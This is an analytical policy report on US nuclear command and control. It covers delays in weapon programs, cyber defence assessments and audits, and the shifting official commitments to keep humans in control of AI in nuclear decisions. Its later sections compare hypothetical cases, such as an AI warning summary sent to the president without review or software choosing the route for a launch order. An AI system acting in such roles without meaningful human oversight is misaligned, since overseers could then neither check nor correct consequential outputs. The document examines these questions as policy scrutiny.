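Long development times are common across the department's major weapon programs, including those for NC3. In 2026 GAO examined 104 of the department's most expensive weapon programs, which will cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 75 conventional major programs, 43 had reached their first usable capability, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take about 12.4 years.

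That average is probably too low because it leaves out six programs, most of them badly delayed, that had not set new dates. Only two of the programs auditors studied in detail had officially postponed their first usable capability by about a year or more, compared with six the year before. But eight others had postponed tests, production decisions or similar steps. GAO takes this as a sign that some final dates are unrealistic, because the programs now have less time for the remaining work.

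A long delay in the E-130J's first usable capability would be hard to detect from outside, because the planned date is classified.

The polar warning satellite program is on schedule, but even if Congress keeps funding it and nothing goes wrong, it will take about 12 years to reach an initial capability, roughly the average that GAO criticizes. The Air Force began the program in 2018, and the Space Force, which later took it over, expects that capability in 2030.

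### Do commercial practices suit nuclear systems?

If the seven practices prevented delays, the programs that use them should be on time more often. The six NC3 programs don't show this. The polar satellites use only one practice, user feedback, and are the only program in the table without a delay. The medium-orbit program has adopted, started or planned all six practices that apply to it, and its first launch is eight months late. (A physical test in the real setting does not apply because the setting is space.)

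These scores are poor evidence that the practices would have kept NC3 equipment on schedule. However, six programs are far too few to prove anything. They are at different stages, and the polar satellites reuse sensor hardware from the geosynchronous ones. Some practices are also meant to bring benefits later, for example by making repairs and upgrades easier.

Program officials have practical objections too. Polar satellite officials told GAO that changing the design in response to users after development would be expensive and cause long delays. The geosynchronous program dropped its digital twin in about 2021 to save money and time. Medium-orbit officials pointed out that nobody can replace the hardware after launch. The Space Force therefore can't put a basic telescope into orbit 10,000 km up and correct it the following month, as a software company can with a new product.

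GAO has a stronger case when the government buys satellites in batches. The Space Force could launch one batch, learn from it and improve the next, which is close to what the companies do. Instead, its medium- and low-orbit programs both order new batches before testing the previous one in orbit. This gets satellites into orbit sooner but gives up much of the learning that is supposed to justify buying in batches.

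### The fast track

In 2018 the department began using a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to produce a working prototype or start delivering equipment within five years. The medium- and low-orbit satellites use it, and the polar satellites, ESS and the FORGE ground system started on it. FORGE used its full five years, then moved to a separate track for software.

Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the fast track with immature technologies, some only at readiness level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 were still on the fast track when GAO reviewed them, and seven of the eight needed more development before troops could use what they produced. GAO contrasts these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. The comparison makes the case for mature technology look stronger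 than it is, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s.

The department's rules on the fast track are ambiguous. They describe it as unsuitable for programs that mainly develop technology, but also allow programs to use it to mature a capability faster. GAO recommended that the department require fast-track programs to start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

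The main difficulty is that, as GAO acknowledges, these programs lack another way to mature technology until it is ready for use. If the department enforced the rule without providing one, some programs would start later and might finish no sooner. In January 2026 the secretary of defense told the department's chief technology officer to reorganize its innovation offices so that new technology reaches the forces faster. If the reorganization works, programs will have a place to prepare technology before they enter the fast track.

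### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The department has accepted much of the criticism. President Trump ordered a review of defense purchasing in April 2025. In November the department published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, and in December Congress wrote related reforms into the defense authorization act for 2026. Officials want faster deliveries, more commercial products, more replaceable modules, and earlier feedback from users. They also plan to use technology maturation plans to guide and oversee fast-track programs, which is close to what GAO recommends.

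The strategy might also let fast-track prototype programs limit their readiness assessments to integration, meaning how well the parts work together. This would direct attention to the kind of trouble the E-130J has had, but officials might then pay too little attention to whether each part works.

The change that could matter most for NC3 is managing programs in portfolios, groups that together provide a capability, instead of separately. NC3 needs its satellites, terminals and aircraft to work together, and it has had a portfolio manager since 2018. But the reform would have to give such a manager real influence over the services' budgets to prevent mismatches like the one between the satellites and the B-52's terminals.

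GAO supports the general direction but notes that earlier reforms with similar aims did not speed up deliveries. In January 2025 it made 14 recommendations on modular design, and by January 2026 the department had carried out only three. The E-130J program had not identified to auditors any steps to follow the secretary's November instructions, although its office later wrote that it was already in line with them.

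Staff losses could also undermine the reforms. Between January and June 2025, more than 48,000 civilians, or 6.3 percent of the department's workforce, were approved to leave through a resignation program. Of the 48 programs GAO scored, 37 reported reductions in staff. One lost 38 percent of its core personnel within a year and replaced only a third of them, though GAO does not name that program and it may be unrelated to NC3. Frequent feedback, new contract types and closer checks on technology all require experienced people, but it is too early to know how much the losses will slow the work.

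### What the public audits miss

A program's condition can't be inferred from its absence from the annual assessment. GAO leaves out classified programs and some whose information is too sensitive to publish. FORGE has no entry because the software track was outside the scope of the review. ESS and the E-4C also have no entries, and the assessment gives no specific reason.

Among the programs that the department did not cancel, the E-130J had the largest fall in estimated cost. GAO attributes the fall to a change in how the program calculated inflation, so it doesn't mean the Navy found a cheaper way to build the aircraft.

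A program may also be missing from the assessment because it is too small. The assessment concentrates on programs that expect to spend more than $1 billion on development or more than $4.5 billion on production, in 2024 dollars. The B-52's low-frequency receiver, at $284 million, and its protected satellite terminal, at $439 million, are below both limits. Most of NC3's 200 or more component systems are probably smaller still. Bomber crews depend on equipment like the receiver and terminal to receive orders, but delays to it are much less likely to appear in a yearly public audit than delays to a satellite or an aircraft.

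## How is the new system protected against cyberattack?

The Department of Defense protects NC3 with separate networks, encryption and more than one route for each order. The new equipment will need more protection than the old, because more of it runs common software and exchanges data over networks. Since 2017 Congress has ordered a yearly assessment of the cyber threat, a new cyber defense plan and an independent review, but very little about the results is public. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of high-risk NC3 systems in January 2026, and the audit's web page still listed no result in September.

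### From isolated to networked equipment

Some older parts of NC3 are hard to attack because they connect to few other systems. The SACCS message network, for example, is not connected to the internet, and few programmers today know its code.

The new equipment is deliberately less isolated. In December 2020, Breaking Defense reported on a speech about a future design called NC3 Next by Lieutenant General James Dawkins, then a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters. He wanted "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces" and a link to the Pentagon's project for connecting sensors and weapons across all the services. He also said that nuclear orders still needed their own hardened links, because commanders can tolerate a patchy connection in most conventional operations but not in a nuclear one.

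In 2026 Cortino and Murphy described upgrades that rely on "internet-like networks and digital services", some of which may be untested in the conditions of a nuclear war. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials have tried to use commercial systems for future improvements.

A connection that lets a headquarters read a satellite's data may also give an intruder a way in. Using the same software in many places adds to the risk, because a flaw found in an office computer may also exist in a command post. Shared software can also make separate routes fail together. In the earlier example of two routes with seven systems each, an order had about a 0.5 percent chance of failing on both. If there were also a 1 percent chance that one software flaw disabled both routes, the chance of failure would rise to about 1.5 percent.

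Commercial suppliers bring in other companies, and the government may not see how secure those companies are. In a 2022 audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds the warheads, GAO found gaps in how the agency and its contractors oversaw subcontractors' cybersecurity. As a result, the agency had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting its sensitive information. The audit didn't cover NC3, but NC3 programs also depend on long chains of suppliers.

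Modern software also needs frequent updates to repair known flaws. But each update changes a working system, and an attacker who corrupted one at its source could reach every machine that installed it. Engineers therefore have to test updates before installing them, which leaves the known flaws open for longer.

### What an attack could do

| Harm | Possible effect | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
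| Blocked or delayed messages | A warning or an order arrives late or not at all | Routes that fail for different reasons |
| False or altered data | Crews see an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one | Authentication codes, and comparison of infrared and radar data |
| Stolen information | An enemy learns how the equipment works | Encryption and checks on contractors |
| Loss of confidence | Leaders doubt information that is correct | Independent ways of checking it |

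Blocking an order is probably easier than forging one, since a forger would also need valid codes. Those codes don't protect against false warning data, because sensor readings don't come from a person with a code card. Dual phenomenology helps, but only if the two kinds of data stay independent. If both passed through the same faulty software, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

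An attacker might make a warning crew doubt its data without altering any of it. If the crew learned that someone had been inside its network, it would have only the few minutes in Blair's timeline to decide whether to believe its screens.

Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* holds that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack NC3 through computer networks, but it stresses how hard it is to get in remotely and take control without being noticed. Lindsay worries more about confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. For example, a country might enter a US network only to spy on conventional forces. Because most NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, American officials who found the intruder might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

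### The yearly assessment

Congress created the annual assessment in December 2017, in section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code. The commanders of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones, must judge whether the nuclear command system could operate through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another country they consider a threat. The January 2024 text of the law on FindLaw requires their report to include recommendations and explain the method and its technical basis. Each commander must also state their confidence that the nuclear deterrent would work against a "top tier cyber threat."

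The report goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the oversight council and then to the secretary of defense, who must send it to Congress within 90 days of the commanders' submission. The council and the secretary may attach comments, but the law requires them to pass on the report itself. This requirement is a useful protection because STRATCOM's commander operates the system he is judging and also sits on the council. The Cyber Command commander's statement provides a second opinion.

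The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must also brief the Armed Services committees every quarter. They must report any "intrusion" (an attack that breaks a system's security) or "anomaly" (a broader term that includes suspicious incidents), or report that there were none. The briefings also cover break-ins at contractors that may have exposed NC3 designs.

The first assessment is classified. Breaking Defense wrote in 2020 that it had "rung alarm bells" in Congress, but the Senate Armed Services Committee and STRATCOM would not discuss it. The main evidence of alarm is the defense authorization act for 2021, in which Congress ordered the secretary of defense to submit a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the assessment's findings. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* give the deadline as October 1, 2021. By the same date,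 the secretary had to establish who was responsible for defending which parts of the system, and how defenders would use sensors and specialist teams to watch for attacks. Congress may have required this because the department had no such arrangement, or because the committees did not trust the one it had.

STRATCOM and two other Pentagon organizations requested a separate classified review. DOT&E wrote in 2019 that the review's results had gone to the highest levels of the department and led to "a significant increase in focus", as Breaking Defense noted. Senior officials evidently took the results seriously, but this doesn't show what was wrong or whether anyone has fixed it.

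### The defense plan

In the defense authorization act for 2024, Congress ordered a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3, meaning a defense designed around what real attackers are likely to do. A team of senior officers from the military departments, STRATCOM, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's network agency had one year to write it, until December 2024. The law, as the U.S. Code reproduces it, requires three elements:

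- "Zero trust architecture". An older network typically checks users at the entrance and then trusts them. A zero-trust network checks the user and the device at each request, so an intruder who gets into one machine can't move freely to the next.
- Telemetry, the records that computers and networks keep of their own activity, such as who logged in and which machines exchanged data. Analysts compare these records with normal behavior.
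- Controls that let defenders investigate signs of a break-in quickly and repair the damage.

These methods suit an office network better than a nuclear one. Suppose monitoring software examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Analysts would face 100 false alarms a day, and a real intrusion might be hidden among them. This is one reason for interest in using AI to sort the alarms. An office can lock out every suspicious user and restore access later, but in NC3 that user might be an officer trying to pass on the president's order. A strict lockout rule could therefore help prevent unauthorized use ("never") but make it harder to carry out an authorized order ("always").

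The law provides for yearly briefings to Congress on the plan through the fiscal 2028 budget, but it doesn't require a public version. The team will disband on October 31, 2028, unless the secretary extends it. Unless Congress renews section 499, the yearly assessments and quarterly briefings will end when it expires on December 31, 2032, just as some of the most important new equipment arrives. By then the first ESS satellites should only just be in use, and neither the E-130J nor the B-52's AEHF terminals will be ready.

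Congress is also considering wider changes that are not specific to NC3. A May 2026 text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add at least three weapon platforms to a demonstration of near real-time cyber monitoring. It would also have the secretary review who is responsible for cybersecurity across the department and reorganize the work where necessary.

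### The Failsafe review

The yearly assessment deals mainly with whether the system would keep working. In the defense authorization act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review, called the "Failsafe" review, that gave more attention to accidental or unauthorized use. It covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, and Congress named cyber risks among the dangers to examine.

Congress told the department to model the new review on one from the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits that committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the White House in the 1990s, argues that the world has changed too much since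 1992 for those steps to be enough now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* also cites cyber technology as a reason for a new review and lists nuclear use after a false warning among the dangers. The organization, which works to reduce nuclear risks, had campaigned for the review.

In July 2024 a State Department official told diplomats in Geneva that the review's findings would inform investments and policy. She said the review would also look for safeguards that the United States could adopt alone or together with rival powers (Bell, 2024, *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*).

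The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Neither that account nor the Congressional Research Service's January 2026 primer gives any findings, so it is hard to tell whether the review led the department to change anything. A copy of the Kirkpatrick committee's final report is now online, so the new one may eventually become public too.

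### The inspector general's audit

On January 12, 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an audit of NC3 cybersecurity (D2026-D000CU-0044.000). Its *Project Announcement* (2026) gives the objective as assessing how effectively the department has acted to reduce cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. It doesn't define "high-risk", which could refer to systems that are easy to attack or to those whose failure would do the most harm. The auditors may revise the objective as they work.

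Congress has required assessments and plans for years, but the laws leave open whether the department's actions have worked. The inspector general is checking this in the audit, which could provide an answer, though the public may never see it. In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General finished *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), a report on whether the department could keep command of those forces after a nuclear attack. The report's page gives only its title and a notice that it is classified and has no redacted version.

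### Is the old equipment safer?

HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that National Nuclear Security Administration officials told GAO that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Weapons that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. Critics of modernization can point to the officials' statement, because if age protects a warhead, it may also protect a radio or a message network.

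The usual reply is that nobody can patch or monitor a computer whose maker stopped supporting it decades ago. The average number of known but unrepaired flaws in a system is the rate of discovery multiplied by the average repair time. If people find 12 flaws a year and each takes 30 days to repair, about one is unrepaired at any time. If testing stretches each repair to six months, about six are. If nobody can repair the system, all 120 flaws found over ten years remain.

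This arithmetic favors new equipment only if an attacker can reach both systems. A hundred flaws in an isolated computer may matter less than one in a computer on a busy network. But isolation is hard to verify on a machine that keeps few records of its activity, because an intruder might leave no noticeable trace. A lack of known intrusions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for old equipment than for new equipment with good monitoring.

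The present system is also not entirely old or isolated. In 2020, Dawkins described its communication paths as a mix of encrypted and unencrypted systems. Years earlier, Admiral Cecil Haney, then the head of STRATCOM, told Congress that the danger to NC3's mission was increasing, citing both aging equipment and digital threats, according to a 2016 chapter by Dunnmon. In 2013, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the government was "not prepared to defend against this threat", according to the foreword to a report by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. The board was judging military systems in general, so its conclusion doesn't show how exposed NC3 was.

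Modernization probably gives attackers more ways in, but the department can't keep the old equipment indefinitely because its parts are running out. It has more choice about what to connect. SACCS has new parts but no internet connection, and the same compromise could work for other equipment that only has to carry short orders. Warning data and voice conferences need faster networks, so they are harder to isolate.

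Mistakes are hardest to fix in satellites, because engineers can send new software to a satellite in orbit but can't replace a faulty chip. Cortino and Murphy argue that designers should therefore build in security "from the silicon up". That makes the ESS program's postponed cybersecurity assessments a particular concern.

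## What have US commanders and Congress said AI may and may not do?

US commanders have repeatedly said that artificial intelligence may help people in the nuclear command system, but only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. Their statements differ on how far human control extends beyond that decision. The broadest promise, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, extends it to the steps that inform the president and carry out his order. Current administration officials have repeated the narrower promise about the decision itself. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded Biden-era AI guidance that contained the broader promise, and his public memorandum contains no nuclear rule to replace it.

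### The 2022 commitment

In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Several words in this sentence matter for the comparison with later statements:

- "Informing" covers what happens before the decision, such as assessing sensor data and preparing options.
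- "Executing" covers what happens afterward, from writing the emergency action message to the crews' final steps.
- The promise applies to ending nuclear use as well as starting it, so a machine could not call off an attack by itself either.
- "Critical" limits the promise. A confidence report on incoming missiles is surely critical, and a maintenance schedule for a radio probably isn't. The review has no list, so officials have to judge the cases in between.

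A human is usually called "in the loop" if a process stops until that person acts, and "on the loop" if it continues unless the person intervenes. For example, software might draft a warning and wait for an officer to approve it, or it might send the warning after ten seconds unless the officer objects. The 2022 promise rules out having a human only "on the loop" for critical actions.

The sentence doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to older automation and allows AI anywhere in the system as long as a person keeps the required role. It is also only a policy, which a later administration can change without asking Congress.

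### What Cotton said in 2024 and 2025

General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until December 2025, spoke about AI often, including to reporters at the command's annual deterrence conference on August 13, 2024. The Washington Times (2024) summarized his position as a ban on using AI to authorize nuclear operations, but the remarks it quoted were less formal. Cotton said visitors to STRATCOM would not find a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He doubted that anyone would want such a machine to decide on the use of nuclear or "even conventional weapons" without humans in the loop. He did want AI to help people analyze large amounts of intelligence data.

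In October 2024 Cotton gave the keynote at a defense intelligence conference in Omaha. According to STRATCOM's transcript, he said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" and that AI "will not replace leadership." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quotes his firmest statement: "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He had just been speaking of "our decision-making capabilities" in general, so "those decisions" might include more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

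Cotton also asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes." A ban on machine decisions doesn't cover this, because software can influence a person's decision through the information it selects. Much of what he described was still a plan, and he said STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in centralizing the data that AI would need, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024).

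At the CSIS event on November 19, 2024, Cotton denied that he wanted AI to make nuclear decisions, as some people had taken the speech to mean. He said he wanted it for "not decision-making, but planning efforts, efficiencies." His two examples were processing intelligence and tracking the status of his forces. He also described a president asking how to carry out an idea. Cotton might now need a couple of hours to answer, and he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes.

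Planning and decision-making are hard to separate in that last example. Suppose software produces five options and drops two because they would take too long to carry out. The president chooses freely among the remaining three but never sees the two that were dropped. Under Cotton's distinction, the software has only helped with planning. But under the 2022 review, choosing which options reach the president is very likely an action "critical to informing" him, so a person would have to take part in it.

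Cotton added that he was probably one of the first combatant commanders to write an authoritative document on the "do's and don'ts" of AI for his command, but he didn't describe its contents. The document would be better evidence of STRATCOM's rules than his speeches, which he gave to reporters, technology specialists and a think tank audience.

Cotton testified to Congress in April 2025 about an assessment of NC3 and the development of its next generation. The Congressional Research Service separately quotes an undated statement that STRATCOM will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. This goes further than "planning efforts" because AI would aid decision-making itself.

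### Three officers in March 2025

Three Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3 at a symposium in March 2025 and described different limits on its use. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes them at length.

Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara gave the narrowest assurance. He said there would "always be a human making the decision on whether to employ this weapon", and that this human would be the president. He was addressing the public's fear that a machine might start a nuclear war, and did not set out rules for AI's use with warning data or communications.

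Major General Ty Neuman, who was in charge of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said communications need a human in the loop because a computer's output is only as good as its data, and the data could be corrupted. But he also wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from national leaders to the forces. He said a human operator could not work out the safest route with signals going in 100 directions, some of them compromised.

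Neuman's two requirements are compatible only if the person and the software check different things. An operator who cannot judge the routes can still confirm that the message is unaltered, and Neuman described the human's job as making sure that the transmitted data is "exactly right." The software would then choose the route. That may not satisfy the 2022 review, because the choice of route is critical to executing an order. An order sent by a compromised route might never arrive.

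Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command talked about using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. She cited testing, validation and "oversight mechanisms" as ways to limit the risks, but didn't specify which steps a person must control. TWZ's reporter summarized the officers' position as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop." Keeping humans "on the loop" is weaker than the 2022 promise, but the phrase is the reporter's, not official policy.

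### What Correll has said

Admiral Richard Correll answered written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation as Cotton's successor. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he answered only "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority for starting and ending the use of nuclear weapons. That answer rules out a decision by anyone else, whether a machine or a general, but it does not cover how the president gets his information.

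When asked about modernizing NC3, Correll promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods." Cotton had used the same phrase in his October 2024 speech, but he also insisted on a human decision. Correll's answer on modernization did not include this condition. He took command on December 5, 2025, with a speech about turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. The article's line about a human in the loop comes from Cotton's 2024 speech.

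Correll testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026. That year he said AI will not replace human decision-making in "advising and executing." The 2022 review used similar wording, but with "informing" instead of "advising." "Advising" suggests a general giving the president a judgment, while "informing" can also cover a display or a line of data that nobody presents as advice. The 2022 review also requires a human in the loop for critical *actions*, whereas Correll referred only to *decision-making*. Under his wording, software might take over an action if officials did not think it involved a decision.

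He spoke about AI at two more events in August 2026. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's modernization tasks. Salem's report on his opening remarks, *STRATCOM* (2026), includes no statement on human control. At a defense intelligence conference in Tampa, he warned that information spreads every war beyond the battlefield. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) deals mainly with that warning, while GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* covers his views on AI in more detail.

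In Tampa, Correll said the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI, including for command and control, would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage." He wanted AI to flag early signs of change for intelligence analysts and to support decisions and war games. He said AI's development should preserve "human judgment" and reduce the risk of miscalculation. GovCIO Media paraphrased him as saying AI will not replace humans for "key decisions." He was speaking about military AI in general and, in these remarks, didn't specify which nuclear decisions he considers key.

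### What each wording allows

The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose infrared satellites detect 30 launches. An AI program reads the missile tracks, the intelligence reports and the messages from sensor sites, and writes a short summary: 30 missiles are probably heading for North America, with high confidence. The military could use the summary in three ways:

1. The software sends it straight to the president's emergency conference, and nobody reviews it first.
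2. The NORAD commander reads the summary and approves it, but doesn't look at the data behind it.
3. Warning crews compare the summary with the sensor data, and the commander makes an assessment from both.

Every official wording allows the third use, so the table compares only the other two. It includes the 2025 law and the 2026 presidential memorandum, both discussed below.

| Wording | Sent without review | Approved from the summary alone |
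|---|---|---|
| 2022 review: human in the loop for "informing and executing" | Not allowed | Allowed, if approval is enough to be "in the loop" |
| Gebara, 2025: the president decides on use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Correll, 2026: no replacement of human decision-making in "advising and executing" | Not allowed, if the summary counts as advice | Probably allowed |
| Section 1638: protect nuclear safeguards | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |
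| 2026 memorandum: AI must be "controllable" | Allowed, if people can monitor and correct the software | Allowed |

Gebara's wording doesn't forbid sending unreviewed summaries to the president, but he did not propose doing so, and existing procedures require the NORAD commander to judge the warning. Those procedures can change, though, and an official could then automate that judgment without breaking Gebara's promise.

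The second use is difficult even under the 2022 review. In Blair's timeline, crews have about three minutes between the first detection and their report. If the software condensed 60 reports that each took ten seconds to read, a commander would need ten minutes to read them all. He would be in the loop, since nothing would go out without his approval, but he would have to take much of the summary on trust.

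The wordings also differ in how they apply after the president decides. Software that picks the route for a launch order helps execute a decision already made, so Gebara's assurance doesn't cover it. The 2022 review covers it if the choice of route is critical, while Correll's formula does so only if that choice counts as decision-making.

### What Congress has put into law

Congress addressed the subject in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. It is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the section names three things to protect:

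- the functioning of weapons systems
- the validation of communications from command authorities, such as a crew's check that an order is genuine
- the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a launch key, so a missile that launched because nobody canceled a countdown would violate the principle. Section 1638 is therefore strongest on the steps after the president's decision, where Gebara's assurance is weakest. It is much weaker on warning and advice. A lawyer could argue that accurate warning is itself a nuclear safeguard, but all three of Congress's examples concern weapons and orders.

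The section also has limited legal force. A statement of policy records what Congress wants the government to do. Committees can question officials about it, and government lawyers can use it to interpret unclear laws. It remains in force under a new president, who cannot repeal it with a memorandum. But it doesn't prohibit any particular use of AI, set a test that software must pass, or withhold money. The word "should" also leaves officials more room than "shall" would. The Air Force would not violate the policy merely by buying software to summarize warning data.

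Congress can use its control over spending to set stricter rules. It restricted the Air Force secretary's travel money to get a report on the future of the airborne command post. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have barred federal spending on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The bill covered only launching weapons and choosing targets, so it would not have barred AI summaries of warning data.

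The Congressional Research Service updated its NC3 primer in January 2026, after the fiscal 2026 defense act became law. The primer cites that act on the airborne command post, but on AI it cites only section 1638. This suggests that section 1638 was still the main AI provision, although a short primer may leave out smaller ones. The fiscal 2027 act gives Congress another opportunity to turn the policy into a binding rule. House and Senate committees worked on versions of that act in May and June 2026, but none would be binding until enacted.

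### The statement with China

The Biden administration also wanted other nuclear powers to promise human control, but China refused at first. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, said in June 2024 that Beijing had rejected the American position during talks in Geneva the month before, The Washington Times reported. Chinese officials argued that merely discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence.

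Five months later, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the American account, they agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the agreement more broadly, as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. But the American account, like Gebara's assurance, covers only the decision. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and included no way to check whether either side was keeping it.

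### Has the present administration kept the 2022 commitment?

The second Trump administration has publicly restated only part of the 2022 review's position. Gebara promised in March 2025 that the president would always make the decision, and Correll has said that AI will not replace people, but neither repeated the full 2022 wording in those remarks. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still cited the 2022 review for the US position and quoted no newer policy document.

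The clearest change came on June 5, 2026, when Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, a directive on AI, and its "associated guidance." That guidance almost certainly includes the framework that Biden's officials published with the directive in October 2024. The framework barred national security agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Its wording on this point was nearly the same as the 2022 review's.

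The 2024 framework applied the promise directly to AI and listed it as a prohibition. Trump's memorandum removed that prohibition without mentioning nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that officials want less human control over those weapons. They replaced the entire Biden policy, which they blamed for slowing AI adoption, and may have dropped the nuclear rule only because it was part of that policy. Section 1638 still applies, because a memorandum cannot repeal a law and this one directs officials to act consistently with the law.

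The new memorandum contains some general protections, requiring national security agencies to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, since an agency could meet the requirement by having a person correct a mistake after it happened, which might be too late in a missile warning.

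The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for their use of AI. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals," so a machine cannot hold a place in it. But a commander can be accountable for an AI summary without having checked it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this approach leaves accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. AI companies' rules are not a dependable substitute for outside regulation, because agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

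A new nuclear rule could still appear in documents that the memorandum ordered. Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons. He set the same deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues." A nuclear rule in the annex could bind STRATCOM without the public knowing it exists.

The Pentagon is also revising the guidance on using nuclear weapons as part of its current nuclear review, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The Biden administration sent Congress an unclassified report on the previous version in November 2024. Heather Williams, who directs CSIS's work on nuclear issues, said at the time that the guidance, like the statement with China, reaffirmed the importance of keeping a human in the loop. Officials will have to decide whether to repeat that language in the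 new version.

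## Where is AI being used or planned in the system?

Warning crews have relied on automatic processing of sensor data since the 1950s, but there is little public evidence of newer kinds of AI in the nuclear command system. The Defense Department has budgeted for machine-learning work on targeting analysis and is studying AI for network defense. In July 2026 the Air Force asked companies for an AI tool to combine scattered Minuteman III maintenance data. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3.

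### What officials mean by AI

Officials use the term "AI" for programs that work in very different ways. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person wrote. For example, a warning program might report any point of light that stays above a set brightness for three observations and moves as fast as a missile. The same data always produce the same result, and an engineer can trace it to a particular instruction.

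Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count such programs as AI, along with expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to a store of facts. They write that the people who plan security for nuclear weapons have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and check.

In machine learning, engineers give a program thousands of labeled examples, such as infrared recordings of missiles and of sunlit clouds, instead of writing a rule for telling them apart. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can then estimate the probability that the object in a new recording is a missile. A program trained for this task cannot translate a radio intercept or predict when a pump will fail.

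A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It can summarize reports, answer questions and write computer code. Engineers call it an agent when they connect it to other software and let it carry out a series of steps, such as searching several databases and combining the results. Mishra and Reiner say that AI in NC3 has so far consisted mainly of tools for single tasks, not general-purpose models like these.

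The table grades each use by the strongest public evidence for it. "In use" means a published account describes the military operating the software. "Funded" means a budget document or contract provides for the work. "Under study" covers experiments and requests to companies for information, and "suggested" means someone has proposed the idea.

| Use | Kind of software | Evidence | Closeness to a nuclear decision |
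|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches | Fixed rules | In use | Very close; crews check the result within minutes |
| Combining missile-warning data | Machine learning | Under study | Very close |
| Combining air-surveillance data | Machine learning | In use | Close in an air attack |
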